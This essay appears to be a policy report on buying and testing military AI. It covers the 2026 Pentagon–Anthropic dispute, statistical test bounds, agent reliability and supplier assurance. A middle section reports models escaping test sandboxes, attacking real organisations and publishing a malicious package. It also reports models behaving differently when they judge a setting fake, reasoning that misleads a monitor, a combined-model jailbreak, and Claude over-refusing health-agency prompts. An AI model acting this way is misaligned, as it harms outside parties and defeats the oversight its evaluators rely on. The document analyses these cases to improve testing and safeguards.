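These views came into conflict in 2026, in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's ruling of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed the Pentagon to use these versions to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it gave the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

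That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Hegseth then made the demand general policy in his January strategy. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered an "any lawful use" provision for "any DoW contract through which AI services are procured".

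Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. Anthropic believed that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake would be. It also believed that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address.

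### Unreliable, or wrong even if it works

Anthropic made two arguments. The first, that Claude can't be trusted to run a weapon by itself, is about the system's maturity, so evidence could settle it. The second, that the law has not caught up with AI surveillance, would stand even if Claude never made a mistake. Better performance might strengthen it, because a model that accurately reconstructs people's movements from scattered records is a more powerful tool for watching a population.

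Both sides often failed to separate objections based on values from objections based on reliability. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that AI can sometimes undermine democratic values and that some uses are "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do." Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". A Pentagon official could reasonably wonder whether any test result would persuade the company to drop them.

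The vehicle finder's supplier could remove that doubt by stating in advance what evidence would persuade it to relax its limits. For example, the contract might lift the ban on munitions once an independent trial shows that the tool mistakes fewer than one ambulance in 500 for an army truck. About 1,500 varied encounters without an error would show this with 95% confidence. Choosing the figure of one in 500 would still require a judgement about acceptable harm, but the army and the company would at least have a specific threshold to discuss.

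If the company objected to the army using the tool to follow protesters' cars inside the army's own country, a trial would not resolve the objection. The company can refuse that work on grounds of conscience, as any firm can, but its knowledge of the model gives it no special authority on whether the army should do it.

Lin's account of the negotiations mentions no error rate or trial that would have ended the ban on autonomous warfare, and no Pentagon test showing that Claude was ready for it. The two sides seem to have argued mostly about who decides and little about what Claude can do.

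### From a deadline to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic, whose account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of sensitive military contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one treats the company as a danger and the other as essential.

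Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order this. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, three days into the war with Iran, in which American forces were using Claude.

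The Pentagon denied wanting either prohibited use. In February its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, the radio station WFMD reported. If so, the limits would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But people can disagree about what counts as "autonomous", and somebody has to settle the question during an operation. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. The Pentagon's best practical objection is to this requirement, since an officer with minutes to decide can't wait for a company to respond.

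Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. The technical evidence before Lin also contradicted Michael. The Pentagon runs a fixed copy of the model, and Anthropic can't see what users ask it, change it or switch it off. The company can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving.

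### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
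| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | In March, blocked the government's measures for the time being | In April, refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

Lin read section 3252 as a law against covert acts that does not cover a company openly insisting on contract terms. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It still distrusted Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism, and Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against protected speech. She also found that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating the contract, although Pentagon rules assign the assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, the day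 after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the judges' reasoning. The majority held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so its good intentions did not matter. Claude's lack of a kill switch did not matter either, because Anthropic shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use systems "trapped in amber". The majority thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required deceptive and subversive acts, and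 that Anthropic had been honest about its restrictions.

The majority was right that a buyer depends on whoever trains the next version, especially if it wants every new model within 30 days, but that is true with any supplier. Developers make models safer largely by training them to behave in some ways and not others. If such training can count as manipulation whenever it might deny the military a function, a supplier that trains caution into an immature model takes a legal risk. It may decide it is safer to say less about what the model can't do.

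At the hearing in May, two judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI helped justify the Pentagon's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Unpredictability is a good reason to be careful with any AI model, but it doesn't distinguish Claude from its replacements.

Lin's ruling removed one designation and left the other in force. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former officials supported the request. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the court would agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour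 of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have decided by early December.

The Pentagon has not waited for the courts. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that in September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. Winning the case would not bring that work back, since Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes. Lawyers in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* also advise defence contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

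### What rival suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" reportedly included in that deal as "safety theater". The memo suggests that OpenAI had negotiated some kind of safeguard, but a competitor's criticism is poor evidence of whether it works. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

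Under Hegseth's January order, those contracts should allow any lawful use. The Pentagon does not seem to have published them, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies dropped their limits or moved them into model training. A company's signature also doesn't show what its engineers think. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity.

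### How limits work, and how they fail

*AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explores these limits through a fictional case. A British defence organisation urgently buys "Raven Assist", a tool that sorts sensor data to help analysts spot threats sooner. The supplier's terms prohibit using it to select targets or guide lethal force. At first the users keep it away from live operations. Then a contractor feeds its output into another system, and the supplier learns that this output helped support a decision about where to send a drone. The customer replies that a person made the decision and that the tool was only one of several inputs. The supplier answers that it wrote the restriction to keep the tool well away from such decisions.

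A contract term such as "no lethal targeting" fails here because it is clear in the contract but becomes vague when applied to a chain of connected systems. The vehicle finder's supplier could do better by prohibiting any connection between the tool and software that assigns weapons, because an auditor could check for one. The supplier would still have to find out about a breach. Anthropic's limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual, and the company could neither enforce them technically nor see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

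A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This works even on a secret network where the supplier can see nothing, but the model has only the information its users give it. Raven Assist could not determine whether the data it sorted was going to a guard post or a drone crew. A model may also refuse legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic worked with the government and other companies on a fix. A unit under fire can't wait for a fix the way a health agency usually can.

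Access controls include user permissions, approval procedures, audit logs and a right to suspend the service. Hogan Lovells recommends them for any restriction that matters, and in the Raven Assist case they might have blocked the contractor's connection. But a right to suspend is hard to use once operations depend on the tool, and secrecy can prevent the supplier from seeing the logs. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene.

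A supplier that could suspend its model during a war would have the power that Michael feared. Anthropic's best answer to the charge of potential sabotage was that it had no such power, which also meant that it couldn't enforce its limits. As a compromise, the buyer could hold the controls. The army could keep the vehicle finder locked out of its weapons network, require a named officer to approve any change, and report the change to the supplier afterwards. Nobody outside the army could then stop an operation, but the supplier would learn of a breach and could refuse to sell the next version.

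The supplier and the buyer would have to agree on the limits before the purchase. Hogan Lovells warns that urgent buyers often skip such questions, and that procurement law often restricts changes to a contract after its award. An army that buys in a hurry may therefore find it hard to change the limits once the tool is being used closer to the fighting.

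## Do tests predict how a system behaves in service?

Buyers have to predict from tests how a system will behave in service, whether they demand proof first, let the system through an approval gate or agree to a supplier's limits. Much of the disagreement over immature systems is about how good these predictions are. Waiting for a trial makes sense if they are good, but if they are poor, the army learns little from a trial that takes months, and the case for learning from use gets stronger.

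How well tests predict failures in service depends partly on the number of trials. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each task is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. A tester can set this chance to 5% and solve for p to find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this 95% upper bound is close to 3/n. The army's target of 30,000 faultless flying hours comes from this rule. Thirty clean trials give an upper bound of about 10%, 300 give 1%, and 3,000 give 0.1%. At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take ten months. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 4,700 in total to reach the same bound.

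*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a tool that turns written descriptions into formal engineering models, checks each model against a standard and revises it until it passes. All 604 test cases eventually passed, though only 309 did at the first attempt. The paper's calculation puts the failure rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for cases drawn from the same mixture of prompts and language models. The bound also covers only conformance to the standard, so an engineering model that passes could still describe the wrong machine.

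Finding a failure doesn't establish how often a system fails either. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives the example of testers who find that an aircraft's terrain warning sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain, but who still don't know its failure rate. Suppose the permitted rate is one failure in 1,000, and the testers count three in 1,000 random trials. A system exactly at the limit would fail three or more times in about 8% of such tests, so they can't be confident that this one exceeds it. They could be confident if they counted 30 failures in 10,000 trials.

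The vehicle finder misses trucks often enough for the army to measure the rate. By a formula in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the army would need roughly 1,500 random trucks to estimate a miss rate of about 4% to within one percentage point, and roughly 6,000 to estimate it to within half a point. The army's 2,000 sightings are enough to estimate it to within one point if each sighting is of a different truck.

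The rarer a failure is, the more testing it takes to show that a system avoids it. In America, roughly one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its driverless cars were no worse. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) notes that Waymo, which makes such cars, had by then driven over 20 million miles on roads and simulated over 10 billion. The simulated miles would make up the difference only if the simulator reproduced everything that causes deaths on real roads. The paper proposes combining the driving record with earlier evidence under cautious assumptions, much like the gradual rollout that Bishop and colleagues suggest. It accepts that some safety targets will still be too high to verify.

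An army may not need such a demanding target. In a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies point out that users will compare an AI system with whatever they had before. Few armies know how many trucks their analysts miss, so they would have to measure the old method too before making that comparison.

### When the field differs from the test

A bound from testing applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. In the winter flights, the vehicle finder marked 96% of the trucks. Four-fifths of them stood in the open, where it marked 99%, and the rest were under trees, where it marked 84%. If the enemy kept four-fifths of its trucks under trees, the tool would mark only 87%, and its miss rate would more than triple, from 4% to 13%, with no change to the software.

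The army can correct for this by reweighting its scores for each setting. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends estimating in advance how often each condition will occur in service and drawing test cases to match, since existing test cases often have a different mix of conditions. An army could do this for weather and terrain using old records, but would find it much harder to put probabilities on how an enemy will behave in a war that hasn't started.

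Weighting test results cannot make up for a condition that was never tested. The army's 3,000 failure-free trials were all over bare fields, so on that evidence alone the failure rate in snow could be anything up to 100%.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a talk by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, about the service's experimental program for recognising targets. The program did well at first with data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When it received data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence in its answers remained at 90%.

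The 90% was the program's own confidence rather than a test score, and the 25% came from an experiment rather than combat. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) listed the story in a news digest that December, so it is too old to be a guide to the accuracy of current software. The story doesn't include the number of trials, and because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, a reader can't tell which change caused the poor result.

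The case does show that accuracy can fall sharply without warning. Simpson was more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy. If the program had reported 25% confidence, its users would have known to check its answers. But a program learns to recognise missiles and to estimate its own confidence from the same data, so both can fail together. Simpson blamed the training data, which is hard to fix in this field because pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians.

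### Errors over many steps

The vehicle finder gives one answer at a time. An AI agent, such as those the Pentagon wants for Agent Network, may take dozens of steps before anyone sees a result, so small error rates compound. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and the steps are independent, the chance that all 50 steps of a mission are right is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in 5,000 steps. Showing that the agent meets that rate would take about 15,000 steps without an error, or 300 error-free missions.

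In practice, steps are rarely independent. An agent may notice its own mistakes, and if it repairs nine out of ten, the 61% becomes about 95%. It may also build on its mistakes. For example, an agent that records a bridge in the wrong place at step 3 will plan later routes over a crossing that doesn't exist.

Errors can also cluster. Suppose the enemy jams communications in one mission out of ten, and the agent gets 10% of its steps wrong in those missions and none wrong in the others. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but about 90% of its missions now finish without an error. The failures all happen under jamming, where only about one mission in 200 is error-free. A commander therefore can't tell from a per-step error rate how many missions will succeed, or which ones. Testers have to run whole missions and record the conditions of each.

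### What current testing takes for granted

Richard and colleagues asked what military testers must assume before a test result can support a prediction. They screened 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, and collected 240 practices. They included a practice only if the document made clear what testers examine, at which stage, and against what criterion. The practices covered eight subjects, including robustness, security and teamwork between people and machines, and ranged from tests of single components to monitoring after deployment.

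The team listed each method's assumptions about the system under test and compared them with seven properties of AI agents, such as persistent memory and the ability to delegate work to other agents. They also interviewed about a dozen specialists found through personal contacts. The eight assumptions that agents weaken fall into four groups.

| Group | What testers assume | How an AI agent weakens the assumption |
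| --- | --- | --- |
| Specifiability | They can describe the relevant behaviour in advance and divide it into classes | The agent puts together new sequences of actions as it works |
| | They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources during the mission |
| | They know every tool and platform the system will connect to | New tools and agents join after certification |
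| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same stable process | A small early variation changes all the later steps |
| | Results stay valid until somebody declares a change | Stored memory changes the agent's behaviour with no declared change |
| | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Components behave together as they did separately | Agents send one another free-form text that no specification covers |
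| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to intervene | The agents' behaviour keeps shifting, and they act faster than a person can follow |

One of the team's invented scenarios shows how dividing behaviour into classes can go wrong. An agent tracks units across a theatre of war and proposes new tasks for them. It suggests moving a maintenance unit between support areas. It also suggests moving the unit that screens the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. A conventional tester would class both proposals as unit reassignments, try one and assume the other works the same way. If the tester tries the maintenance unit, the agent passes. Better classes would account for what each unit is doing at the time, but there may be far too many such distinctions to list.

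In another scenario, an agent tracks the ships around a naval task group across successive watches. Each new officer inherits the agent's inferences mixed in with its observations. If the agent inferred on Monday that a distant contact was a fishing boat, the officer on Thursday may see it listed as a fishing boat, with no sign that this was an inference. Nobody has changed the software, so nothing prompts a retest. The navy could restore the system it tested by wiping the agent's memory, but that memory is part of why it bought the agent.

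The evidence for the team's conclusion is indirect, because they reasoned from descriptions of agents and testing methods and did not test an agent themselves. They also read only public documents, so secret programmes or testers whose practices are undocumented may have solved some of these problems. The review gives good reason to doubt confident predictions about agents in command and control, but it doesn't measure how often such predictions fail.

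### Tests that reached real systems

More direct evidence came from AI companies in the summer of 2026. In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a sealed test by exploiting an unknown software flaw and had entered another company's systems. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and reported its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In these tests a model has to break into a fictional machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that built the test environment. They broke into the systems of three real organisations. One model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed within about an hour.

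Anthropic first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which also covers a fourth incident that its first search had missed. Anthropic concluded that the models had been too quick to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and too willing to cause harm to finish a task. Its checks before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. They covered a great many situations, but none combined mixed signals about whether the setting was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. That combination then arose by accident in Anthropic's own tests.

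These incidents are a poor basis for estimating a failure rate. The six runs in the July report work out at about one in 23,500, but four of them were attempts at the same exercise, so the average gives little idea of what would happen in another exercise with the same fault. The models were also running without some of the safeguards that Anthropic adds for ordinary customers, which Anthropic believes would have blocked the attacks.

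Anthropic then recreated the situation in a simulation. The model that had published the package, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third. But in all the harmful runs, the models had described the setting as at least partly fake, so Anthropic is unsure how far the results apply to the real world.

An agent may behave differently when it judges that it is in an exercise, which seems to be a new obstacle to prediction. The vehicle finder, by contrast, draws the same boxes whether or not the army staged the video. The agent's results in exercises could be better or worse than its results in service, and more exercises of the same kind would not reveal which. It might also mistake a real emergency for part of a drill and fail to respond.

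Better isolation of the tests would have prevented the Anthropic incidents. An army that rehearses on a network linked to live systems should check every link beforehand and monitor the traffic during the trial. But isolation also makes a test less realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took unauthorised actions.

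### What testers can still show

Richard and colleagues identify ten narrower claims that they think testers might still support. None of them covers human supervision, which needs different methods.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can do a defined job in defined conditions | Scenarios sampled from the declared conditions, as for driverless cars | An enemy's actions are harder to list than types of road |
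| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the result looks good | Step-by-step review of recorded actions | Review takes a lot of labour, and automated judges make mistakes |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Formal rules, and a program that blocks violations | Mission goals are often too vague to turn into rules |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs, then monitoring in service | A steady average can hide unstable behaviour on particular tasks |
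| Testers can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs, replays and deliberate edits to the agent's memory | Few systems record where each memory came from |
| Corrections reach everything that relied on an error, in time | Trials of deletion, rollback and repair | Harm builds up before the correction reaches every copy |
| Testers know how the assembled system differs from its parts | Trials that rearrange the agents, and attacks on the whole system | Practice is immature and covers few scenarios |
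| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately garbled messages, and structured handovers | Standards for handovers are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread | Planted faults | A message can have the right form and the wrong content |
| Testers can detect abilities or goals that arise only in combination | Measures of behaviour over time | Nobody has validated the thresholds for an alarm |

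Limiting an agent's mission does the most to make testing manageable, because testers can properly sample a small set of conditions. An agent that only recommends ammunition deliveries from three depots to one brigade can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than one that plans a campaign. The army loses some of the flexibility that made an agent attractive, but that trade-off is worthwhile for an immature system.

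Executable constraints can protect against some failures that no test has found. In the screening unit scenario, the army could write a rule that no such unit moves in the day before an attack without the commander's approval. A separate program would check each order against the rule before sending it. The rule applies however the agent arrived at its proposal, so testers can concentrate on the checking program, which is much simpler than the agent. The check will still fail if the database lists the wrong role for the unit, and it can't stop a danger that nobody thought to write a rule about.

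*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) summarises a trial of a related method on a robot arm for grasping space debris. Engineers formalised 20 requirements, such as avoiding collisions and limiting force, and ran software that monitored whether the arm met them. The software detected faults that the engineers had planted. But hardware limits caused problems for some requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation, so testers should also try the checks on real equipment.

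Judging a whole plan is harder than enforcing a rule. Breaking Defense (2025) reports a US Air Force experiment in which AI produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked. People had to pick out the viable ones, and at that speed human reviewers will soon fall behind.

Another language model could do some of the sorting, but a persuasive explanation can mislead it. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions raised the false-positive rate of such judges by up to 90%. Anthropic found a similar weakness when it ran one of its monitors on the record of the booby-trapped package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning described everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A judge that sees only the actions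 can't be misled by the reasoning, but it will miss some bad intentions, so testers should probably run the judge both with and without the reasoning.

Good test results for each part of a system don't guarantee good results for the whole. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt combined two models to carry out harmful requests. The combination produced unsafe output 43% of the time, although neither model complied more than 3% of the time on its own. The experiment was a deliberate attack and didn't involve a military planning system, but it is reason enough to include attacks on the assembled system in testing.

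Testers can also measure how much an agent varies from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates this into whether the agent succeeds each time, whether it takes similar actions in a similar order, and whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time may fail one attempt in ten at every task, or it may always succeed at nine tasks and always fail at the tenth. The success rate alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but in the second, the army can keep using the agent for the nine tasks it completes reliably.

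Testers can easily mistake luck for improvement if they don't know how much results normally vary. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of ten ways of coordinating AI agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the variation between runs. Testers also need to vary the tasks. If an agent plans the same delivery 3,000 times without a mistake, the 1-in-1,000 bound applies only to that delivery.

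After fielding, testers can monitor the agent's inputs and its behaviour, such as which tools it calls and in what order. Many monitors compare recent behaviour with a continually updated baseline, which can hide a slow decline. Suppose an alarm sounds when the success rate falls two points below the previous week's. If the rate drops by one point a week for ten weeks, the agent gets ten points worse and the alarm never sounds. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the system as certified and regularly giving it a sample of the real inputs. If the fielded agent's answers begin to differ from the copy's, the agent has changed, but testers still have to work out which is right.

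### Evidence with an expiry date

Even good evidence goes out of date, often because of changes the army didn't make. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications rely on a model that another company maintains. That company may update the model without telling the system's owner, who then can't keep the version that passed the tests. They want the safety case, an assurance case about safety, to incorporate new results continually. An army that runs its own fixed copy, as the Pentagon does with Claude, avoids unannounced updates but still has to decide what to do about new versions.

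Retesting everything after each update is rarely practical. If a model changes every 30 days, testers who want to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 before the next version arrives need 100 independent trials a day, all without a failure. Richard and colleagues suggest screening each declared update to decide which evidence still holds. They also point to medical devices, where the American regulator can approve a limited range of future changes in advance. An army could agree that the vehicle finder's test results remain valid after a new map display is added, but not after the camera is replaced.

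To apply such rules, somebody has to write down what each result depends on. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for this. A defeater is anything that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim. In the paper's example, unexpected turbulence higher up defeats the claim that a small drone can safely fly in the current wind. A card records who found the defeater and how, where it applies, what reduces the risk, what risk remains, and what should prompt another look. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two case studies but have not yet studied how well practitioners use them.

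For the vehicle finder, one card might cover the claim that it marks 99% of trucks in open fields. The defeater is new camouflage, the early sign is a rise in the number of trucks that only a second analyst finds, and the remaining risk is that the tool and the analyst miss the same trucks. If the enemy usually changes its camouflage every month, the claim should lapse after a month unless a new trial supports it. A claim that the software runs on the drone's computer could last until somebody changes the computer. Each claim can have its own expiry date, so one out-of-date result need not take the whole system out of service.

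An agent's behaviour may also change before its approval is due for renewal, and the army should then review the approval early. Nobody has established how much the behaviour must change before an army should retest the agent, restore an earlier version or withdraw it, which Richard and colleagues regard as a main unsolved problem. An army that fields an agent anyway would do well to start with short approvals and lengthen them only after several renewals in which the new evidence agreed with the old.

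## Can a buyer check what a supplier claims?

The army can test how the vehicle finder behaves, but it can't learn from test flights who took the training photographs or who drew the boxes. It needs facts like these to judge how far its test results apply. If the supplier wrongly says that a quarter of the photographs showed snow, the army may plan too few winter trials. To check the claim, the army has to see the photographs or rely on somebody who has.

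The supplier may not know everything about its photographs either. Suppose the small company bought them from a data collector and sells its model to an integrator. The integrator fits the model to the drone's software on behalf of a prime contractor, the large firm that holds the army's contract. The gaps in knowledge between army and supplier then recur between each buyer and seller in the supply chain.

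| Party | What it knows | What it often cannot see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data collector | Who took the photographs and who drew the boxes | What anyone will use them for |
| Model developer | How it trained the model, and where the model failed in its own tests | How carefully the collector's staff worked, and where the army will fly |
| Integrator | What it changed to make the model run on the drone | The training data, and sometimes the model's weights |
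| Prime contractor | How the complete drone performs | Most of what happened before the model reached the integrator |
| Armed force | The terrain, the enemy and the results in use | The training data and the weights |

Some of these gaps exist for commercial reasons, since a rival with the weights could copy the product. Others come from military secrecy. The army can't tell the company which border it plans to watch, so the company may spend months improving the tool for the wrong landscape.

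*Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024), a study for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, drew on interviews in 2023 with 28 people from government, industry and academia, and on a workshop with 11 industry representatives. It found that government bodies often understood the AI they bought less well than its makers did, that suppliers had little incentive to be open, and that nobody had settled who should check what. One official called the origin of training data the "biggest issue". Others worried about who else was using a model, presumably because an enemy with a copy could practise deceiving it.

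### A system card in six parts

Powell and Oswald propose that the supplier and buyer fill in a system card together. They prefer it to a model card because many safeguards are outside the model, for example in the analyst's screen. They also considered the flowcharts that engineers use to link evidence to broad goals such as fairness, but found these laborious to write and hard to compare. The last column of the table gives invented entries for the vehicle finder.

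| Part of the card | What it covers | A useful entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Version, purpose, how heavily the organisation depends on the system, who fills in the card and who assesses it, main concerns | "Amber: weak under trees" |
| Mission and legal compliance | Users, permitted and prohibited uses, alternatives without AI, legal basis, licence | "Analysts working without the tool find 90% of trucks" |
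| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work, a contact at each firm, the origin of the data, hardware, computing power and models, and a risk assessment | "A tenth of the photographs came from a firm that has closed" |
| Performance and security | Results split by condition, reasons for choosing each measure, incident rates, reports from people who attacked the system | "99% in the open, 84% under trees" |
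| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy | "Error rates for farmers' pickups as well as army trucks" |
| Future reviews | Users' training, monitoring, a way to report errors, dates for updates and reviews | "Review before the first flight over snow" |

The buyer completes the second part alone, because the supplier can't judge the legal basis of a secret operation. Both must contribute to the supply chain part. Powell and Oswald would like at least one person at the supplier to have a security clearance for each sensitive project, so that they can discuss the intended use openly. If the supplier still won't say where its data came from, the buyer fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

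### What counts as evidence, and who judges it

A supplier could fill the whole card with sales talk. One official complained that people could "just write down an opinion" on the model cards already in use. Powell and Oswald therefore want evidence behind each claim, such as a test result, an audit, a certificate or an impact assessment.

They weigh two ways of deciding which evidence to accept. A fixed set of tests would make it easy for the army to compare five systems for finding vehicles, but some of the tests would suit a chatbot better than a drone. A free choice of methods would let suppliers use tests that fit their products, but they could also pick tests that make those products look good. They settle on a short list of approved methods, with guidance on choosing between them and completed cards as examples. They leave the list itself for later work, though much of the framework's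 value depends on it. They also expect the buyer to run its own performance tests in most cases, since a supplier can't fully reproduce the conditions of use.

The people who fill in the card should not also assess it. Powell and Oswald's interviewees wanted the assessors to include technical, legal and ethical experts and somebody close to the operation. One suggested a board that advises a senior officer. But there were too few experts to review every system, and a board might be reluctant to take responsibility for a system that no member fully understood. Assessors could also visit suppliers' premises and obtain results from independent trials. They would repeat the review on set dates and after reported errors.

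Most interviewees didn't think the process needed an outside oversight body. But Powell and Oswald warn that internal assessors may judge their own organisation's work too leniently, and suggest seconding people from industry. A secondee may know more about the technology, but the buyer would have to check that their employer has no stake in the sale.

The framework doesn't set a pass mark. Powell and Oswald say that each organisation must decide its own red lines, and ask whether a supplier's refusing to say where training data came from should count as a warning sign. For a tool that helps choose targets, it surely should. Their report gives good reasons for each part of the card, but they illustrated the framework with hypothetical cases and recommended trials on real ones, so the report doesn't show that the card catches bad systems.

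### Bailo and what else Britain has adopted

GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, already had a tool for part of this job when Powell and Oswald wrote. Bailo stores machine-learning models and their model cards in one place, and GCHQ has published its code for anyone to use. Each card goes through a technical review and a policy review. For the vehicle finder, the technical reviewer might ask whether the results cover winter, and the policy reviewer whether the intended use is lawful and within the organisation's rules.

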